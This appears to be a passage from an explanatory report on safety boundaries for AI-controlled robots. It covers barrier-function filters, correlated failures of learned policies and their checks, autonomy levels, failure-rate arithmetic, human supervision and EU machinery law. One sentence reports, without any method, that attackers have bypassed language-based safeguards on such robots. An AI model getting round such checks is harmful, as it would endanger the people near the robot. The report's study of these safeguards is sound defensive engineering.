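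One common method for the action gate is a control barrier function. This is a number, h, that is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. If the delivery robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person and the current distance is d, then:

h = d − 0.5

The filter permits a command only if:

(rate of change of h) + α · h ≥ 0

The constant α sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin. If the person stands still and the robot drives towards them at speed v, h falls at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α · h. With α set to 1 per second and a policy that keeps asking for 1 m/s, the filter does the following:

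| Distance to the person | h | Highest permitted speed | Speed sent to the motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.6 | 0.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter does not change the command until the robot is 1.5 m from the person, then slows the robot smoothly. If the robot can also move sideways, the filter selects the permitted command closest to the original. For example, if the policy outputs 0.8 m/s towards the person and 0.6 m/s sideways when the robot is 0.7 m away, the filter cuts the forward speed to 0.2 m/s and keeps the sideways speed, so the robot can still drive past.

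The filter's guarantee depends on an accurate model of the robot. With α at 1, the robot never has to brake harder than 1 m/s², its maximum. With α at 2, the filter would allow full speed until the robot was 1 m from the person and then require braking at 2 m/s², which the robot can't do. Even at full braking, it would stop exactly at the 0.5 m limit, so any delay would bring it too close. The person's movement also matters. If they walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, then at a distance of 1.5 m the robot has to back away at 0.6 m/s, and a wall could block its path.

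Or adds that a barrier function can't check whether the measured distance is correct or whether the action makes sense. It also needs commands in a form it can evaluate, such as speeds, but some learned policies output plans or internal codes. Researchers have started using vision-language models to define barrier functions for learned policies. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that such methods rest on rigorous theory, but that absolute guarantees remain hard to establish in complex, unmodelled surroundings.

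Kim and colleagues describe how the two gates could work together when a child walks towards the path of a household robot carrying a hot pan. The slow check identifies the pan as hot and raises the minimum distance from 0.3 m to 1 m. The fast filter then enforces the new distance while the robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away. If the decision gate only rejected the plan, the robot would freeze with the pan in its hand.

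In this hypothetical example, the filter keeps using the 0.3 m limit until the slow check finishes, which may be too late. If the child is already 0.7 m away when the limit changes to 1 m, h drops from 0.4 to −0.3 and the robot has to back away with the pan. Kim and colleagues suggest making the action gate more cautious while the decision gate is still working. Here, the robot could start with the 1 m limit whenever it picks up a pan and reduce it only after the slow check finds that the pan is cold.

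### When the policy and its check fail together

Two checks give much less protection if one fault can disable both. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 tasks, and a check misses one dangerous action in 100. If their errors are unrelated, a dangerous action gets through once in 100,000 tasks. If the same situations tend to cause errors in both, and the check misses half of the policy's dangerous actions, one gets through every 2,000 tasks.

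The simplest fault that the policy and the filter can share is a crash. If both run in one program, an error in the camera code can stop both. They can also share an overload. If the filter runs on the same graphics processor as the policy, it may slow down in a crowded scene, when the robot most needs it.

Wrong information about the world is harder to detect because every program keeps running. The result is what Or calls a silent failure, in which the system approves an action that is not permissible in the real situation, or approves one without enough evidence. By this definition, a robot that drives blindly through an aisle has failed silently even if the aisle is empty.

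In an example from Or, a warehouse robot travels at 1.2 m/s. It takes 0.25 seconds to react, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 m, so it needs 0.95 m to stop. A pallet blocks its view, leaving only 0.8 m of floor that it can rely on being clear, but an outdated map shows the aisle as free. The planner proposes a shortcut, and the instruction to drive to a pallet passes a check. The low-level controller uses the same map and accepts the speed.

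Or's remedy is to approve an action only if it is safe in every situation consistent with the evidence. Here the robot would have to assume 0.8 m of clear floor. Slowing to 1 m/s would be enough, because it could then stop within 0.77 m, including the margin. This works only if something, such as a separate distance sensor, detects that the map is out of date. A second program reading the same map could not detect this.

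Such a dependence can easily arise with Tabbara and colleagues' filter. Its first step uses the vision and language part of π0.5, the policy that Liu and Thapa Magar tested with a rotated camera. In the main tests, the filter supervised a simple scripted controller. If it supervised π0.5 instead, the policy and the filter would interpret the scene through closely related networks, and both could easily miss the same object. Kim and colleagues warn that even models from different companies may share training data and therefore make the same mistakes.

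*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), reports that attackers have also bypassed language-based safeguards. A speed limit in a motor controller doesn't process language, so words alone can't change it.

### Harm within every physical limit

Suppose somebody asks a robot to water the plants, and it starts to pour water over a laptop. A safety PLC, a certified speed limit and a barrier function around people would all allow the movement, because the arm moves slowly, touches nobody and uses little force. Only software that can recognise the laptop and predict that water will damage it can stop the arm.

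Some writers on AI safety conclude that current robot safety measures are applied at the wrong layer. They think engineers have largely solved the problem of robots bumping into people, while almost nothing checks the AI model's decisions. The same movement can be harmless or dangerous depending on facts that force sensors don't measure, such as whether the robot is passing a knife to an adult or a toddler.

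The gap is real, and better motor controllers won't close it, but engineers have solved less of the problem than the argument implies. Certified stops work well for fixed arms in factories, but there is no finished safety standard for how a balancing humanoid should come to rest after a fault. A robot with a bare motor board has no certified limits.

Kim and colleagues argue that physical limits and checks on meaning each cover what the other can't, so adding checks on meaning isn't a reason to remove the physical limits. A physical filter can't detect that handing over a knife is dangerous in a particular situation, and a model that can detect this is too slow to prevent a collision. Training the AI model to behave safely improves its usual behaviour but doesn't block a bad action when the training fails. If a check on meaning misses the laptop, the speed and force limits still protect somebody's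 hand. Without those limits, a model may correctly identify the hand but react too late.

Slow checks are most useful before the robot moves. A ten-second delay before the arm picks up the water only makes the user wait, but once the arm is carrying the water at 0.25 m/s and is half a metre from the laptop, the check must finish within two seconds. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) presents SafeGate, which compares a task with a library of known hazards before it starts and then monitors conditions while the robot works. When a dangerous task matches nothing in the library, SafeGate prompts the user to add a new entry. The tests on real robots were only qualitative, so they don't measure how often SafeGate misses a hazard.

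A library of hazards can't list everything that might go wrong in a home. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) suggests that a robot that does many different tasks may need a safety check with equally broad understanding. Such a check would probably be another large model, as hard to verify as the policy it supervises. The robot could ask a person whenever it was unsure, but frequent questions would overwhelm the operator and slow the work, and the robot wouldn't ask when its model was confidently wrong.

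## How the strength of the boundary limits autonomy

The four questions about an execution boundary have different answers for the four kinds of system. Each row below describes a typical design, with timings from the earlier examples:

| System | Can a command go round it? | How long can it take to react? | What happens when it fails? | What evidence supports it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTOS on a separate microcontroller | No, if only the microcontroller has wires to the drives | Calculable; 1.1 ms for the software | An outside watchdog can stop the motors | Response-time analysis; a certificate for some kernels |
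| Safety PLC | No, if it controls safe torque off | Calculable; 125 ms from scanner to drive | The outputs switch off | Certification up to PL e or SIL 3 |
| Linux and ROS 2, with a gate and a motor timeout | Yes, from a program with administrator rights | Only measurable; a ROS 2 executor can add 160 ms | The motor controller's timeout stops the robot | The team's own tests |
| Software-only robot with a bare motor board | Yes, from any program that can reach the pins | No known limit | The motors may keep turning | Demonstrations |

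A robot in the bottom row should perhaps have less freedom than one with a safety PLC, but this also depends on who else can stop the robot and how much harm it can do.

### Four degrees of autonomy

A robot's autonomy level is how much it does without a person approving or watching its actions. The scale below is a rough working one, not a standard:

| Degree of autonomy | What can stop a dangerous command | Nearest published level |
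|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | The person, before the robot moves, and the machine's own boundary | 2 |
| A person watches and can stop the robot | The person, during the movement, and the machine's own boundary | 3 |
| Unattended in a closed area | The machine's own boundary; a fence keeps people away | 4 |
| Unattended among people | The machine's own boundary | 4 or 5 |

The published levels run from 0 to 5. SAE, an engineering association, wrote them for cars in its standard J3016, and ISO/IEC 22989 later extended them to other AI systems. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, distinguishes them partly by who provides the fallback when the system can't cope. Up to Level 2, a person controls the machine. At Level 3, the system does the main task in defined conditions while a person monitors it. (SAE, however, lets a Level 3 driver stop watching the road, as long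 as the driver takes over when prompted.) At Level 4, the system provides its own fallback and must stay within the conditions it was built for.

The two scales don't match exactly. Level 4 covers both a robot behind a fence and a robot in a busy corridor, although the robot in the corridor can hurt far more people.

### Removing the supervisor

A person who watches a robot and can stop it is part of the execution boundary. In its guidance for sites that handle dangerous chemicals, the British safety regulator HSE similarly treats an operator as part of the safety system if a safety function needs the operator to act. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one time in a hundred.

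If dangerous commands are rare, at most about one a year, the accident rate is:

accidents per hour = dangerous commands per hour × chance that the boundary fails × chance that a person is in reach

Suppose a learned policy gives one dangerous command in 10,000 hours, and the robot's software catches nine out of ten of them. A supervisor catches nine out of ten of the rest, so together they miss one in a hundred. The other figures are also invented:

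| Situation | Chance that the boundary fails | Chance that a person is in reach | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with people nearby | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Unattended among people | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Unattended among people, with a better boundary | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Unattended in a closed area | 0.1 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ |

Without the supervisor, accidents are ten times as frequent. To restore the earlier rate, the manufacturer has to make the machine's own boundary ten times as reliable. This is the main argument for tying autonomy to the strength of the boundary.

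The closed area has the lowest accident rate even though its robot has the weaker boundary. But the 0.001 figure depends on a fence and a gate switch that stops the robot when somebody opens the gate. The switch is also a safety function, and if workers tape it down, the figure no longer applies.

Multiplying the two failure chances also assumes that the supervisor and the software fail for unrelated reasons. If the supervisor watches through the robot's camera and stops it with an app on the robot's computer, one crash disables both the software and the supervisor's ability to stop the robot. IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for chemical plants and similar sites, normally requires a manual stop, such as a push button, that doesn't depend on the safety controller (IEC, 2003).

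### When dangerous commands are frequent

Many robots need their boundary far more than once a year. In a crowded workshop, an arm may start to move towards somebody several times an hour. If the boundary fails, the next dangerous command arrives within minutes, so the accident rate depends on how often the boundary fails:

accidents per hour = PFHd × chance that a person is in reach

With a person in reach 10% of the time, the results are:

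| Boundary | PFHd | Accidents per hour | Accidents among 1,000 robots running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control system, at best | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | about 9 a year |
| Robot safety function at the limit for a single channel | 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ | about 4 × 10⁻⁸ | one every 2.6 years |
| Safety function at the upper limit for PL e | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | one every 11 years |

The second row uses the ISO 10218 limit mentioned earlier. In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, a member of the standards committee recalls that agreeing on this limit took years of debate. A single-channel controller can meet it if a dangerous fault occurs on average once in 62 years and self-tests detect 90% of such faults. The same writer considers design errors, which the formula leaves out, a bigger concern than random hardware faults in complex technology.

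The formula also underestimates the accident rate if nobody notices the first dangerous movement after the boundary fails and switches the robot off. With ten dangerous commands an hour, and a one-in-ten chance each time that somebody is in reach, the chance of an accident within the first hour is 65%. For a robot that nobody checks, the accident rate therefore approaches the PFHd itself, which is ten times the rate in the table. A supervisor who is too slow to prevent the first dangerous movement can still reduce the risk by switching the robot off before the next one.

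### What an uncertified control system can claim

The 10⁻⁵ in the table is the lowest dangerous failure rate that engineers may assume for an ordinary control system, not a measured rate. It corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 11 years. IEC 61511 applies this limit when a fault in the system could create the need for a protective device. HSE applies it more broadly. If a designer needs a lower rate than 10⁻⁵ to show that the risk is tolerable, HSE treats the control system as safety-related, and it must meet the requirements for safety systems.

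Even a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ has to be justified. According to a help page from the automation company Omron, IEC 61508 requires the designer to demonstrate the assumed failure rate, identify all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failures, and keep the control system separate from every safety system. Someone who programs a speed limit in one line of Python has usually done none of this.

IEC 61511 also lets engineers claim that an ordinary control system reduces risk only by a factor of less than ten. To claim more, they have to design it as a safety system. According to a podcast from the safety consultancy Kenexis, the current clause keeps this limit and allows no more than two ordinary control protections to be counted in any one accident scenario.

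The delivery robot described earlier had five protective layers inside Linux. If its team counted a factor of ten for each, it would claim a risk reduction factor of 100,000. Under the IEC 61511 rules, it could claim less than 100, and only for layers that are independent of each other, which layers sharing a kernel are not. The standard also notes that part of the control system may have started the dangerous event, which makes a planner's own program a poor place for the check on that planner.

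These rules are for process plants and don't bind robot makers, but they give a reasonable estimate of what this kind of software can achieve. In 1,000 simulated trials, the software layer in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. It missed about one in 26, which is better than the tenfold reduction in the rules. But when conditions changed during an action, the robot continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases, so a factor of ten would have overstated the protection.

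### Human supervision has limits too

By HSE's figures, a typical operator reduces the risk about tenfold, roughly the maximum for an ordinary control system. A robot maker can't count on even this much if the danger develops quickly, because HSE's figures are for plant operators, whose alarms should leave enough time to assess the situation and act. A person and a robot that start 2 m apart and approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s meet after 0.77 seconds. A supervisor who takes two seconds to press the stop button will be too late, no matter how carefully they are watching.

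HSE requires an alarm system, including its operator, to meet SIL 1 or SIL 2 before the operator's response can be counted as failing less than one time in ten. The operator then needs training in a written response to each alarm that is simple, obvious and always the same. The alarm has to stay in view while it is active, and the employer has to check the operator's workload. Somebody who watches ten robots on a screen has little of this support. If they look at each robot a tenth of the time, nine out of ten sudden events will start while they are looking at another robot.

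European law also discourages designs that depend on constant attention. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, lists "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" among its ergonomic principles. A manufacturer would have trouble following that principle if its safety case required someone to watch a robot constantly for a whole shift.

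Adding a supervisor doesn't always make up for a weak boundary. Approving each action in advance gives the supervisor more time to think, but someone who has approved hundreds of harmless actions may approve the next one without reading it. An approval also can't account for a person who walks in afterwards. A robot strong enough to hurt somebody therefore needs its own way to stop, even if a supervisor approves every action.

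### Small, slow robots

ISO 10218-1:2025 allows some robots to have a weaker boundary because they can do little harm. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, set out the conditions for what the standard calls a Class I robot:

- The moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg.
- The tip of the arm can't move faster than 250 mm/s.
- The arm can't press with more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kg.

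The robot has to meet all three limits through its physical design. A heavy arm that a safety function slows to 250 mm/s doesn't qualify, because it could move faster if that function failed.

The force limit draws on experiments at the University of Mainz that measured when pressure starts to hurt. Fifty newtons is below that point for every body part tested. A 10 kg mass moving at 250 mm/s carries only about 0.3 joules, while a 90 kg humanoid releases about 800 joules when its centre of mass drops by 0.9 m.

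Safety functions on a Class I robot need only PL b or SIL 1. PL b allows almost 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, so it requires hardly more reliability than the most that can be claimed for an ordinary control system. Such a robot could run unattended among people and have about one accident per million hours, as in the first row of the earlier PFHd table. For most people, that accident would be a painless push or squeeze.

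The allowance covers the bare arm, not the tool it holds. An arm with a camera and an identical arm with a welding torch are in the same class, but the torch can burn someone at any speed. The company that builds the complete system has to assess that risk and may need PL c or higher. Ferraro and colleagues point out that a higher level can be difficult to add afterwards. If a stop function needs both a PL b robot controller and a PL c tool controller to work, the whole function can be rated at most PL b when only those levels are known. To reach a higher level, the builder has to improve the robot's controller or add a separate safety function outside it.

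Most mobile robots don't qualify either, because the weight limit includes a moving base. Ferraro and colleagues also found that the standard isn't entirely clear about how to measure the force. The contact area is listed as at least 0.5 cm² in an annex but 1 cm² in a table, and the same force produces twice the pressure on the smaller area.

How strong the boundary must be depends on how much harm the robot could do as well as how autonomously it works. A toy-sized arm can work alone all night with very little protection, while a large industrial arm needs a reliable protective stop even when an operator is standing next to it.

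### A strong boundary does not make a robot competent

A robot with an excellent protective stop may still do its job poorly. Suppose its policy steers it into the protective field three times an hour, and a person has to approve each restart. The robot hurts nobody, but it can't run unattended, because someone has to stay nearby all day.

Exponent distinguishes faults from functional insufficiency, in which every part works as designed but the system can't handle the situation. Its example is a mobile robot that the maker has tested in mapped warehouse aisles but not at loading docks. At a loading dock, the robot's safety PLC will still stop it for a person in the protective field, but won't help it recognise an unfamiliar obstacle that its certified sensors can't detect, such as the edge of the dock when the scanner points only straight ahead.

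A more competent policy gives fewer dangerous commands, which lowers the accident rate in the formula for rare commands. A maker could in principle rely on this and save money on the boundary, but it is hard to prove that dangerous commands are rare enough. To show with 95% confidence that a policy gives one less than once in 10,000 hours, the maker needs about 30,000 hours of realistic testing without a dangerous command. To show a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for PL d, a robot would have to run for three million hours, or about 340 years. A large fleet could collect those hours faster, but every retraining changes the policy being tested.

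A protective stop is simpler than the policy and changes less often, and engineers have established methods for estimating how often its hardware will fail. That makes the boundary a better basis for a safety claim, even if the policy prevents more accidents in practice. Exponent adds that a less autonomous robot that works reliably in a narrow role may be a better product than one whose autonomy requires much more evidence.

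### Changing autonomy while the robot runs

*Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) proposes software that changes a robot's degree of autonomy during operation. The software has five "gears", including observing, suggesting, planning and executing, which determine what an agent may do. It also has four higher-level governance states, called stable, meta, assisted and regulated, and chooses between them using evidence from the running system.

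Ramaswamy and Wang tested the design on a model of an assembly cell with three UR5 arms. They ran 10,000 simulated episodes, with fault sizes based on American measurements of how robot arms lose accuracy. The system detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent version, and detected them 3.5 times as fast. Because the single-agent version missed almost everything, the comparison provides little evidence of how the system would do against a good conventional monitor. They also prove that the robots never collide under a stated set of assumptions, which a real cell would have to satisfy.

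The accident formula shows why it could help for a robot to change how it operates when the situation changes. If somebody walks into a closed area, the chance that a person is in reach rises from perhaps 0.001 to almost 1. The risk becomes about a thousand times as high, so a robot that was safe enough before has to slow down or stop.

But the program that switches the robot's limits is part of the execution boundary. If it fails to detect a person, the robot keeps operating under the looser limits meant for an empty room. The forklift described earlier has the same weakness because it relies on an AI model to detect workers. A detector that people depend on for their safety needs to be as reliable as any other protective stop.

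Handing control to a person is also slow. The supervisor has to understand the situation and decide what to do, and a moving arm may hit somebody in the meantime. The robot should therefore reach a safe state on its own before it asks for help. Ramaswamy and Wang's lower gears would be most useful for problems that develop gradually, such as a joint that is losing accuracy.

### What European law requires of learned safety functions

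The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It sets rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that can operate at different levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct them at any time. If software provides a safety function, the maker must enable it to record data on its safety decisions and keep the data for a year.

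The movement-space rule comes close to requiring an execution boundary, and so does a more general rule that errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Nobody can guarantee that a large learned policy is free of errors, so in practice something outside the policy has to keep its errors from leading to hazardous situations.

The regulation also restricts how a machine's autonomy can change at run time. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A robot could lower its speed limit when somebody approaches, but it couldn't raise the limit above the approved value, even if its policy's confidence had increased.

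Stricter checks apply when machine learning provides the safety function itself, such as a neural network that detects people and triggers the protective stop. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists such components among six categories that an outside body must assess. When the network is built into a machine, that body assesses only the safety system, not the whole robot. A learned policy that only picks up boxes doesn't need outside assessment on that ground, as long as something else keeps people safe. Makers therefore have a financial reason to keep the learned policy out of the safety function.

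The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving". Many robots use a network that learned during training and no longer changes. Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers behaviour learned during training as well as behaviour that keeps changing in use. Intertek sells product testing and certification, so it has an interest in a broad reading, but the reading is sensible because a frozen network can miss a person just as easily as one that is still learning.

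A second EU law, the AI Act, was supposed to add more detailed requirements. In 2026, the EU took machinery out of the part of the Act that applies the rules for high-risk AI directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these have to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explanation from a French workplace safety organisation, notes that the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them. Until the new requirements arrive, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the relevant machinery rules.

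Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves a gap of two years. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a worker, so the driver has to brake. An unattended forklift would have no driver to do that. The article overstates the gap when it says that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific rules, because requirements for outside assessment and for recording safety decisions will apply from January 2027. But the regulation does lack detailed requirements on training data, bias and quality management, as the article says. For about 18 months, a company could sell a learned person detector for a robot in Europe without a binding AI-specific rule on the detector's training data.
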